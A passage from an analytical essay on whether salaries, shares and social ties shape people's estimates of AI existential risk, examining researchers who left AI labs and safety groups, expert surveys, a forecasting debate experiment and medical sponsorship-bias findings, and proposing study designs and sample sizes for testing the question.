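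Her colleagues' answers could change this interpretation. Suppose the people who stayed were at 30% until she left and at 35% a year later, after an alarming new model came out. Their log-odds rose by 0.10 while hers fell by 0.05, so she dropped 0.15 relative to them in one year, faster than before she left. Her salary may therefore have influenced her earlier estimates. But physics teachers read fewer AI papers, so she may instead have missed the news that worried her old colleagues. The tester can check this by asking everyone a few factual questions about recent AI releases, then looking only at the people who left but kept up with the news.

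Background drift can be much larger than this. Robins (2025) estimated AI existential risk by assessing eleven claims in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. A year later he reconsidered the same claims in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, and his odds had risen more than sevenfold. If he had quit a safety job in between, and quitting had halved his odds, they would still have ended up almost four times as high as they started. The follow-up also gives his earlier estimate as 3.38% instead of 2.76%, so a tester should use the original dated statement rather than a later account, even the person's own.

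If people tend to lower their estimates before they leave, the field's average is a poor guide to informed opinion. Suppose ten colleagues all start at 20%, and three come down to 5% and leave. The remaining seven still average 20%, but the original ten now average 15.5%. Nobody has exaggerated, but a survey of current staff would miss the three who changed their minds.

### Forced exits are worth more

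When someone chooses to leave the field, a change of belief may have caused the exit. A person who is becoming less worried about AI risk might leave partway through that change and keep lowering her estimate afterwards, for reasons unrelated to her salary. By contrast, a funder's collapse or an institute's closure removes the financial stake from worried and unworried people alike.

Forced exits give a stronger test than chosen ones, as some invented probabilities illustrate. A tester might say that in the year after a chosen exit, a leaver's estimate has a 0.5 probability of falling relative to her old colleagues' if stakes drive estimates, and 0.35 if evidence does. The 0.35 is fairly high because people who choose to leave may already have doubts, which often continue. If her estimate falls, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4 in favor of stakes. After a forced exit, such as an institute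 closing, there is no reason to expect the staff to be losing faith, so the probability of a fall if evidence drives estimates might be only 0.15. With the other probability still at 0.5, the ratio is about 3.3, which would take a reader from even odds to a 77% chance that stakes drive estimates.

The failure of FTX forced some people out in this way. Oxford University's closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 may be another case, since it followed years of administrative friction unrelated to whether AI had become safer. In 2017, eight of the institute's staff drew probability curves for the arrival of human-level AI, and a researcher could ask them to do so again. Eight people are too few to measure a modest effect, and timelines are only one input to risk, but few other groups have any baseline. The staff also knew for some time that the institute was in difficulty, so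 their prospects changed before it closed.

Many people who lose a job in AI safety find another one in the field. Studying only those who left for good would bring back the original problem, because leaving for good is a choice. The tester should instead compare everyone affected by the closure with similar people elsewhere, then divide the difference by the share who left the field. If 20 of 40 staff left, and the group's average fell by 0.10 in base-10 log-odds relative to the comparison group, the effect on each leaver was about 0.20. That would take someone from 20% to just under 14%. The calculation assumes that the closure had no effect on the 20 who stayed, which is doubtful if they had to impress new donors.

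### People who left AI companies

Most of the well-known departures are from AI companies. People who leave these companies lose a stake in AI looking safe, so if incentives affect their risk estimates, those estimates should rise after they leave.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI freely. Nobody seems to have recorded a risk estimate from him before that, so any change after he left cannot be measured. By his own account, though, his beliefs changed before he left. He said at the time that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. Sara Brown of MIT Sloan reported that he gave this change of mind as one reason for leaving, along with his age, 75.

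Hinton's later estimates have hardly changed. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, he first gave a figure in 2023, about a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences, and raised it a year later. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI takes over, which he called a "wild guess". In October 2026 he gave the same range for extinction within the next few decades.

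Hinton's percentage has stayed steady, but his timeline has shortened. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he used to think such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it could be ten or fewer. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about four times as high each year as the same risk spread over forty. But Hinton also says he isn't making a prediction and gives a number only to convey that the danger is serious, so small changes shouldn't be given much weight.

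Of these leavers, only Daniel Kokotajlo gave a usable estimate both before and after leaving. In 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, he wrote in an online discussion that his p(doom) was something like 80%. In June 2024, after resigning, he told the New York Times that the chance of AI wrecking humanity was about 70%. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which put shares worth at least 85% of his family's net worth at risk, though OpenAI later said it would not take them. He then led a nonprofit that forecasts rapid AI progress. Both changes gave him more reason to sound alarmed, yet his estimate fell by 0.23 in log-odds.

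The two figures are round numbers given in answer to slightly different questions, so "no clear change" describes them better than "a fall". They do rule out the idea that he became alarmed only once his job was to warn about AI risk, but his work for AI safety nonprofits before he joined OpenAI could still have influenced him.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and two years later he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die (Fortune, 2023). He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the risk of a takeover over the next year is nearer 10% than 1%. He is probably far more alarmed than he was in 2023, but the newer figure covers a single year and doesn't require anyone to die, so no one can calculate how far his estimate moved. There is no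 sign that his renewed tie to OpenAI made him less concerned.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention than any of these, but it is the least useful for this test because he seems to have published no estimate before or after. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on the initial training of models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. 凤凰网's September report credits him with a figure above 10%, but that figure is Evan Hubinger's, who replied to Coxon's post. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and described the danger in much the same terms, even though he kept his job at Anthropic and the stake that Coxon gave up. One pair is weak evidence, especially since Hubinger spoke up because he agreed.

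### People who became sceptics, or already were

Critics of AI safety would expect some people to worry less once they stop working among worried colleagues. The founders of Mechanize look like an example. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which had money from funders concerned about AI risk, and left in 2025 to start a company that aims to automate the economy. They now had a stake in a startup's success rather than a nonprofit's reputation, and that success depends partly on the public accepting rapid AI progress.

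In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence, and that developers have made language models steadily more controllable by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them. Barnett and his coauthors conclude that claims of near-certain extinction have almost no empirical support. They give no probability of their own, and someone who put the risk at 5% or even 20% could agree with much of the essay.

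Barnett was already sceptical in 2023, when he put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and kills everyone in the single digits, though he gave a higher figure for human extinction or disempowerment in general. By the time his critics called him a traitor, he had been arguing publicly against slowing AI down for about two and a half years. His scepticism came before the company, so selection explains his move better than a change of heart does. There is less evidence about the other two. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records that Erdil expected US economic growth to exceed 5% a year around 2055 to 2060, while Barnett expected this around 2035 to 2040. These are timelines rather than risk estimates, but they show that two future co-founders could disagree by 20 years about the pace of AI and still want to speed it up.

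Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes a more gradual change. He moved away from a set of ideas that he absorbed between 2016 and 2019 around MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, which ran workshops on clear thinking) and a related summer camp. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (Sempere, 2023), he puts the chance of doom at about 10% and says that he is partly arguing against his past self. His estimate seems to have fallen, but he gives no earlier figure to show by how much. It is also unclear whether any financial stake changed, since he was still forecasting AI risk when he wrote the essay.

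Some of Nuño Sempere's reasons concern the evidence, such as his view that many early arguments described a kind of AI unlike today's neural networks, and others concern the people. In the forum version of the essay, he quotes a CFAR co-founder who had left the organisation and described a usually hidden aim of making workshop participants scared of AI and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. In the discussion that followed, someone who had been to two of the workshops said neither had seemed dishonest. The co-founder's account is the closest thing here to a confession from a former insider, but it contains no estimate, and people who leave an organisation unhappily often remember it harshly.

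Sempere retreated to an estimate of 10%, which is about the number Hinton uses to raise the alarm. A test of whether estimates fall when people leave the field therefore has to measure how each person's estimate changes.

### Why nobody can add these cases up

Even with a few more examples, counting how many leavers became more worried and how many became less worried would mostly measure who gets noticed. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), while a researcher who decides that the danger was overblown and takes a job in another field probably tells a few friends.

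Suppose that of 100 people who left the field, 60 became less worried, 20 became more worried and 20 didn't change. If half of those who became more worried speak out, but only one in twenty of those who became less worried do, the public hears ten warnings and three recantations, even though three times as many people became less worried. Public statements can also overrepresent people who became less worried, because critics of AI safety have reason to publicize a prominent defector.

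Such a count would miss many of the people who left OpenAI. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Most of them are not among the well-known cases. Some may have had no opinion to share, but others had a strong reason to keep quiet. Simon Willison reproduces a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for life. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested shares probably worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that most gave in.

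Friendships and past statements also outlast the job. Kokotajlo has written that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect even people who think they are immune, and that he struggled with this himself at OpenAI. Sempere notes the reverse case, that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to become more worried about AI, and he suspects social pressure is the cause. A defender replied that AI risk sounds so strange at first that people need time and company to take it seriously.

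Comparing people who relocate with people who change careers can separate the influence of friends from that of pay. A researcher who moves from Berkeley to Lisbon but keeps her salary loses much of her daily social circle, while one who changes career but stays in Berkeley loses only the salary. If estimates fall mainly among people who move away, friendships matter more than pay. People in both groups chose to make the change, so the tester would still need their estimates from before they decided.

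A person's new job can also influence their estimate. One contributor to *Casebash's Shortform*, a discussion thread that turned to Mechanize, worried that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their not changing their minds. The worry applies equally to someone who leaves an AI company for a nonprofit that campaigns against it. In both cases, the person's estimate is most revealing later, when evidence arrives that should push them away from the view that now pays. For Mechanize's founders, that evidence would be a serious failure of control in a deployed model, and for a campaigner it would be several years in which much stronger models caused no serious harm.

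### A survey that nobody has run

No one appears to have surveyed former AI safety workers, though a survey would be fairly cheap. The tester could use archived staff pages and grant databases to list everyone who has worked at the main organisations since about 2015, find out where they are now, and ask those who left, along with a matched group who stayed, for a risk estimate. She should also ask the leavers why they left and, before seeing their estimates, record whether each exit was forced.

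She would need about 63 leavers and 63 stayers, with estimates from before and after the departures, to detect a difference of 0.20 in log-odds, assuming the same variation between people as in the earlier funding example. Few organisations have lost that many people, so the study would have to cover several. The earlier estimates would be harder to find than the people. If a leaver had no recorded estimate, she could ask old colleagues what the leaver used to think, but their memories would probably shift to fit what the leaver did next.

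Employers could avoid the problem by asking new staff for an estimate in their first week, then every six months, and for several years after they leave. An outside firm should hold the answers so that managers never see them. The first-week answer matters most because it is the only one the job has had no time to influence.

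## Do funded people give higher estimates than unfunded people who think alike?

Leaders of the AI safety field are much more worried than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers answered a survey before an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, their mean was 34%, and none gave an estimate below 5%. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023 for a similar outcome within 100 years.

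Part of this gap may come from the wording. The leaders' question didn't mention AI, so someone who also feared nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would have included those dangers, which can make a difference. For comparison, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that one caused by AI will. The leaders also read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction alone below 10%, and added that a permanent loss of human power might not make the future bad.

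Selection could explain the rest. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the answers to the main extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers answered 19% or more. That is about 330 people, several times the number of leaders. If the field recruited only from that quarter, its median would be at least 19% even if nobody's salary had ever influenced their estimate. The summit's guest list was also selective. One researcher who discussed the results thought the guests came largely from one cluster of opinion, which he guessed represents about 30% of thinking on the subject.

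A useful test therefore has to compare the leaders with people who were equally worried to begin with but aren't paid to work on AI risk.

### Putting a price on a stake

Whether someone is funded is a poor measure of their stake, because two people with the same donor can have very different amounts to lose. It is better to measure what a person would lose if most people decided that AI was safe, and what she would lose if they decided it was dangerous. The people and sums in this table are invented.

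| Person | Loses if people decide AI is safe | Loses if people decide AI is dangerous | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy analyst at a safety nonprofit, who earns $110,000 and could earn $80,000 elsewhere | $30,000 a year | Nothing | High estimates |
| Engineer at the same nonprofit, who earns $200,000 and could earn $400,000 at an AI company | No income | Nothing | Neither |
| Safety researcher at an AI company, with $2 million in its shares | Her role, but probably not her pay | $1 million, if new rules halve the share price | Low estimates |
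| Grantmaker who earns $150,000, could earn as much elsewhere, and kept $500,000 of shares from an old job at an AI company | No income | $250,000, on the same assumption | Low estimates |

To fill in such a table, the tester needs to know how much of each person's income comes from each donor, when the grant ends, what shares the household owns and what similar people earn in other jobs. The tester also needs a separate measure of standing, such as the share of a person's speaking invitations that concern AI risk, because money isn't the only incentive. The engineer could double her pay by leaving the nonprofit, so something other than money keeps her there. It may be conscience, or it may be that people in her circle admire her for the work.

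The stakes in the last two rows are probably common. Many people in AI safety have worked at AI companies or still do. One member of the rationalist community briefly looked at grantmakers and reported financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, a funding platform, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. A study that labelled all these people "funded by AI safety" would group people with opposite stakes, and the effects of those stakes could cancel out.

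Shares also allow a fairly clean comparison. Two safety researchers who joined the same company a year apart, with the same views and the same job, may now hold shares worth very different amounts because the share price rose between their offers. If owning shares lowers people's estimates, the richer one should now be less worried than the other. But early joiners may believe more strongly in the company, so the tester would still need to know what both thought when they joined.

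A stake may affect people's opinions about policy more than their risk estimates. Many safety researchers enjoy building and training models, and a pause in AI development would stop that work. One of them could sincerely put the risk at 30% and still find reasons to oppose a pause, so a tester who asked only for the estimate would miss the effect.

### Matching people who think alike

After measuring each person's stake, the tester pairs each person who has a large one with someone who has little or none. The two should work in the same field, know the arguments equally well and have held the same view before either expected any money. A short quiz measures knowledge better than asking people how well informed they feel. Evidence of the earlier view should come from a dated source, such as a student essay, a forum post or an old survey answer.

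Matching people on estimates they gave after some of them were funded can hide the effect of funding. Suppose two students both put the risk at 5% in 2022. One takes a grant, and by 2024 the money has raised her estimate to 15%. A tester who matches people on their 2024 estimates will pair her with an unfunded man who has been at 15% all along, instead of with the other student. If the pair still agree in 2026, the tester will wrongly conclude that funding makes no difference.

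Matching can also make funding appear to affect risk estimates when it doesn't. Suppose a tester pairs funded and unfunded people who say that AI safety is the world's most important problem. Suppose also that unfunded people say this only if they are worried, while some unworried staff at safety nonprofits say it because their colleagues do. The funded group would then give lower estimates on average, even though funding hadn't changed anyone's estimate.

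| | Worried people, who say 30% | Unworried people, who say 5% | Average estimate, everyone | Average estimate, those who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unfunded people | 20, who all agree | 80, none of whom agree | 10% | 30% |
| 100 funded people | 20, who all agree | 80, half of whom agree | 10% | 13% |

The two groups have identical estimates overall, but among people who agree with the statement, funded people's estimates are 17 points lower. A tester who compared only those people would conclude that funding lowers estimates. Comparing people with equal knowledge can mislead in the same way, because an unpaid person who has read everything on AI risk probably did so out of fear, whereas an employee may have read it for work.

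Matching funded and unfunded people on a single estimate recorded before the grant can mislead, because people's answers vary with their mood. Suppose someone who usually says 20% and someone who usually says 5% both say 10% when a tester matches them. If only the first is funded, the tester will later see their estimates move back toward 20% and 5%, and may attribute the difference to the money. Averaging several answers from before the grant reduces this problem.

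Rejected applicants may be the best comparison group, because they wanted the same work and their applications record what they thought at the time. A funder that scores applications could compare the people just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should differ little except in funding. Rejected applicants may still hope for a grant next year, so any gap in estimates should be clearest for those who gave up and found other work. But people may give up because they have stopped worrying about AI risk, so the tester should also report the result for all rejected applicants.

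### Eight weeks of argument

No published study has made this comparison. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the closest experiment, which brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people for each side. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned side were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them.

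Both sides earned an hourly fee. They debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for a million years.

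| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median estimate, start and end | 25%, then 20% | 0.10%, then 0.12% |
| Mean estimate, start and end | 28.4%, then 23.8% | 0.54%, then 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Raised their estimate | 0 | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error |
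| Lowered their estimate | 6 | 4 |

The concerned group's median fell by 0.12 in base-10 log-odds and the sceptics' rose by 0.08, so neither side was much more stubborn than the other. Together, the changes closed about 8% of the gap between the two medians.

Little of that change came from the debate. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not be catastrophic, and the sixth gave no reason.

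This is some evidence against the incentive-inflation hypothesis. If the concerned participants thought that Open Philanthropy rewarded high estimates, they had a reason not to lower theirs in a study it was funding, but six lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, the published report uses aliases, which would have made it harder for a donor to punish anyone. The most common reason for revising was also easy for people in the field to accept, because it implies that their warnings were working. The evidence would be stronger if someone had concluded that the danger had never been large.

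The remaining gap doesn't show that money keeps the concerned side's estimates high. The sceptics had no career in AI safety to protect, and their estimates barely changed either. The same project also paid them for more hours than the concerned side, and they still didn't adopt the funder's view, though a few weeks' fees are a tiny incentive. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, since each side could state the other's best arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues say the lack of convergence raises the question of how far beliefs depend on explicit arguments, on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on "non-epistemic factors", and they cite research on motivated thinking. They raise this question about both sides and did not test it.

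The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most economically important thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

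Salaries in AI safety are unlikely to have led unpaid sceptics to a figure of 30%, so the basic worry evidently doesn't depend on having a stake. A critic could reply that the incentive is to make the danger look urgent, since nobody gets a grant to prevent a disaster in 2450. That reply fits the data, but so does an honest disagreement about how quickly the world can change. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned side thought about what happened to large animals after humans arrived.

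The experiment couldn't separate the effect of money from the effect of opinion, because participants were chosen for their opinions and no measure of their financial stakes was published. A repeat should have four groups: worried people who earn their living from AI safety, worried people who don't, sceptics who do, and sceptics who don't. If money matters, the two worried groups should respond differently to the same reassuring evidence. Sceptics who work for AI safety organisations would be hard to find, but some AI company employees could form a fifth group with a stake in the risk being seen as low.

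### Knowledge without a salary

People who earn their living from AI safety also know more about it than most AI researchers, so if they give higher risk estimates, the reason may be their knowledge rather than their income. To tell which, a tester needs estimates from people who know the arguments but have no financial stake, or from people who have just learned the arguments.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Most knew little about the field's ideas. For instance, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation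 in answers.

Even that small correlation may be partly due to differences between people's jobs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Every average that Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If those seven also knew the term much better than everyone else, they could account for a large part of the correlation. A better calculation would use only the academics. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey, so they are a poor sample of the field.

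Field also ran an experiment that avoids the problem. He randomly gave each participant one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article that didn't mention extreme risks. Worry rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people were left by that stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

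The Harvard event in March 2026 had a much clearer result. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, then a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, then questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean rose from about 50% to 57%.

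| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

About an hour of argument raised newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 points, though presumably few of them had any stake in the answer. This supports the idea that arguments alone can produce high estimates, but it doesn't show that the arguments are sound, since a persuasive speaker can also mislead. Some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher estimate after the talk. Soares also co-authored the study and has a stake in high risk estimates. The self-described experts' estimates fell slightly, but only two of the ten changed their answers.

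Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as people who didn't. This seems to conflict with Field's correlation, but everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Knowledge may make little further difference among people who are already worried.

The AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of how much of the gap in estimates knowledge could explain. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. In log-odds, that difference is about a third of the distance from 5% to the leaders' 25%. This comparison is an uncertain guide because worried people also think more about the subject. The remaining two-thirds could come from selection, wording, deeper knowledge or money.

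Students provide a similar comparison. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), about 40% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a class in AI were more likely to agree. If those students hoped to work for AI companies, their career interests gave them a reason to disagree. But some may have taken the class because they were already worried about AI.

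### Comparing people with different employers

If a stake in AI's success lowers risk estimates, researchers in industry should give lower ones than academics. In the AI Impacts survey, the two groups gave the same median probability for the worst outcome, though industry researchers gave a slightly higher median for an extremely good outcome (12.75%, compared with 10% in academia). This counts against a large effect of working in industry. The comparison could easily miss a small one, because so many people answer 5% and plenty of industry researchers own no shares in a leading AI company.

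LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, allows a similar comparison. Its *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. These groups have different employers and different reasons to want AI to look safe or dangerous. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between their beliefs. However, the panel's early questions were mostly about how fast AI would advance, and someone could gain from exaggerating the danger without exaggerating the speed.

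In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI risk being high, yet they were slightly more worried than the experts about an event of this size. This makes it hard to argue that superforecasters dismiss the dangers of AI in general, or that working on AI makes people exaggerate all of them. The argument about incentives has to be about extinction in particular, where superforecasters and experts have differed widely. A salary would also matter most there, because the field raises much of its money by warning of extinction. But few of the panel's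 experts depend on AI safety donors, so we can't tell from their answers whether such donors' money has an effect.

### What medicine found when it compared sponsors

Medical researchers have compared funded work with independent work on a much larger scale. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers on whether studies of drugs and medical devices turn out differently when the manufacturer sponsors them. It reports risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in sponsored studies by how often it happens in others.

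| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on side effects favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence for the ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The estimate for side effects is too imprecise to be useful.

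Selection is a problem here too, because companies may pay mainly for studies of products they already expect to work. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of the usual quality checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment, so those checks didn't explain the difference. Cochrane concludes that sponsored studies have an industry bias that the checks don't detect.

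The last row of the table is the most useful model for AI risk. Conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies. Selection of promising drugs doesn't easily explain this, because a company that sponsors only promising drugs should get good results and conclusions that match them. The evidence comes from only six papers, and the interval almost reaches 1.

A tester could do the same with papers on AI safety. One group of coders would rate how alarming the findings are from the methods and results alone, and another from the abstract and conclusions alone. If donors' money inflates stated risk, conclusions should overstate the results more in papers funded by AI safety donors than in publicly funded papers. Papers from AI companies might show the opposite. There are enough papers for a large study, and no author would have to reveal their finances. But the test would measure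 how people present their findings, which may differ from the risk estimates they hold.

### How many people the comparison needs

Before collecting any answers, the tester has to decide how small an effect she wants to be able to detect. If money raised estimates by the same proportion as it raises the share of favourable drug studies, an estimate of 20% would become about 25%. The two quantities are too different for this to be a prediction, but it makes five points a reasonable target. The number of people she needs in each group is

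$$n = 2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{difference}}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 59 leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points therefore takes about 370 people in each group, and detecting ten points takes about 92.

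A survey the size of the leaders' is too small to reliably detect even the larger difference. With 59 people in each group, the smallest difference she could reliably detect is about 12.5 points. Even if the two groups had the same average, money could still be adding almost nine points to the funded group's estimates. That is more than the median AI researcher's estimate, so the headline "no significant difference" would be misleading.

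Finding 370 funded people would be difficult. At the 15% response rate that AI Impacts achieved, the tester would have to invite about 2,500, and there may not be that many people whose income depends on AI safety donors. Colleagues also influence each other, so surveying ten people from one nonprofit gives her less information than surveying one person from each of ten nonprofits. If she recruited ten people per organisation, and differences between organisations accounted for a tenth of the variation in estimates, she would need about 700 funded and 700 unfunded people instead of 370 of each.

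Having people's estimates from before the grant would help more than contacting more people. If those estimates correlated at 0.7 with current ones, adjusting for them would remove about half of the variation. She would then need about 190 people per group to detect a five-point difference and 47 to detect a ten-point one, before allowing for shared workplaces. A funder could collect the earlier estimates by adding one question to its application form, as long as the people who decide on grants don't see the answers.

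## How estimates moved with news about AI capabilities

News about AI capabilities, meaning public evidence of what AI systems can do, reaches everyone who follows AI in the same week, regardless of their employer. This makes it convenient for comparing people with and without a stake in how high risk estimates are. If evidence drives the estimates, they should move by similar amounts in both groups, measured in log-odds, and sometimes fall, whereas a stake in high estimates should make people resist reassuring news.

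Even a modest difference in how strongly someone reacts to alarming and reassuring news adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alarming news should double the odds of catastrophe, reassuring news should halve them, and the two alternate, so that the evidence cancels out. Someone who starts at 10% and reacts equally to both rises to 18% and returns to 10%. Someone who reacts half as strongly to the reassuring news, in log-odds, rises to 18% but falls only to 14%. After five such rounds, the first person is still at 10% and the second is at 39%.

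News should change a person's risk estimate only if it surprises them, so a tester needs to know what each person expected beforehand. The tester also needs to know how alarming the news is, and a single release can be both alarming and reassuring. A model that writes much better code and follows instructions more faithfully suggests that powerful AI will come sooner, but also that developers can control it. People outside the dispute should rate how alarming each piece of news is before the tester looks at anyone's reaction.

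### Earlier dates, the same risk

The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers span the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which makes them the longest record of how people with little stake in AI safety reacted to news about AI capabilities.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | – | 2164 | 2116 |
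| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving that outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving that outcome at least 50% | 3% | 9% | – |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, mean | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, through loss of control, mean | Not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reports this as a fall from 45 years away to 37. Both descriptions are accurate, but the calendar date is the better measure of surprise. When events match a forecaster's expectations, the date stays the same while the number of years remaining falls.

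In the next survey, only fourteen months later, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both surveys. Researchers now expected 21 of them sooner and 11 later, with an average change of one year.

Some of the jump could come from surveying different people, since the 2023 survey added four publication venues. But where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from the two original venues answered much like everyone else. The format of the question matters more. The half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the machines 34 years away, while the half who gave years for fixed probabilities put them 17 years away. This difference is larger than the jump, but it shouldn't have caused it, because each survey gave the two formats equal weight.

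The risk answers hardly rose. One reason is that respondents had to assume the machines will exist when they answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, so expecting them sooner doesn't directly affect the answer. The extinction questions asked in both years had no deadline, so someone who already thought the machines would arrive eventually had little reason to change those answers. An earlier expected arrival necessarily raises only the risk by a given date. Suppose a researcher thinks the machines would bring a 5% risk of catastrophe soon after they arrive, and news raises her probability of their arriving by 2050 from 40% to 55%. Her risk by 2050 rises from 2% to 2.75%, while her overall risk stays near 5%.

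An earlier arrival could also leave less time to prepare, which would raise the 5% itself. But the public letters about AI safety and the first serious government efforts at regulation in 2023 might lower it. Capability news apparently changed the researchers' views on when the machines would arrive, but changed their views on what would happen afterward very little. In all three surveys, the median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of the machines' arrival was 20%.

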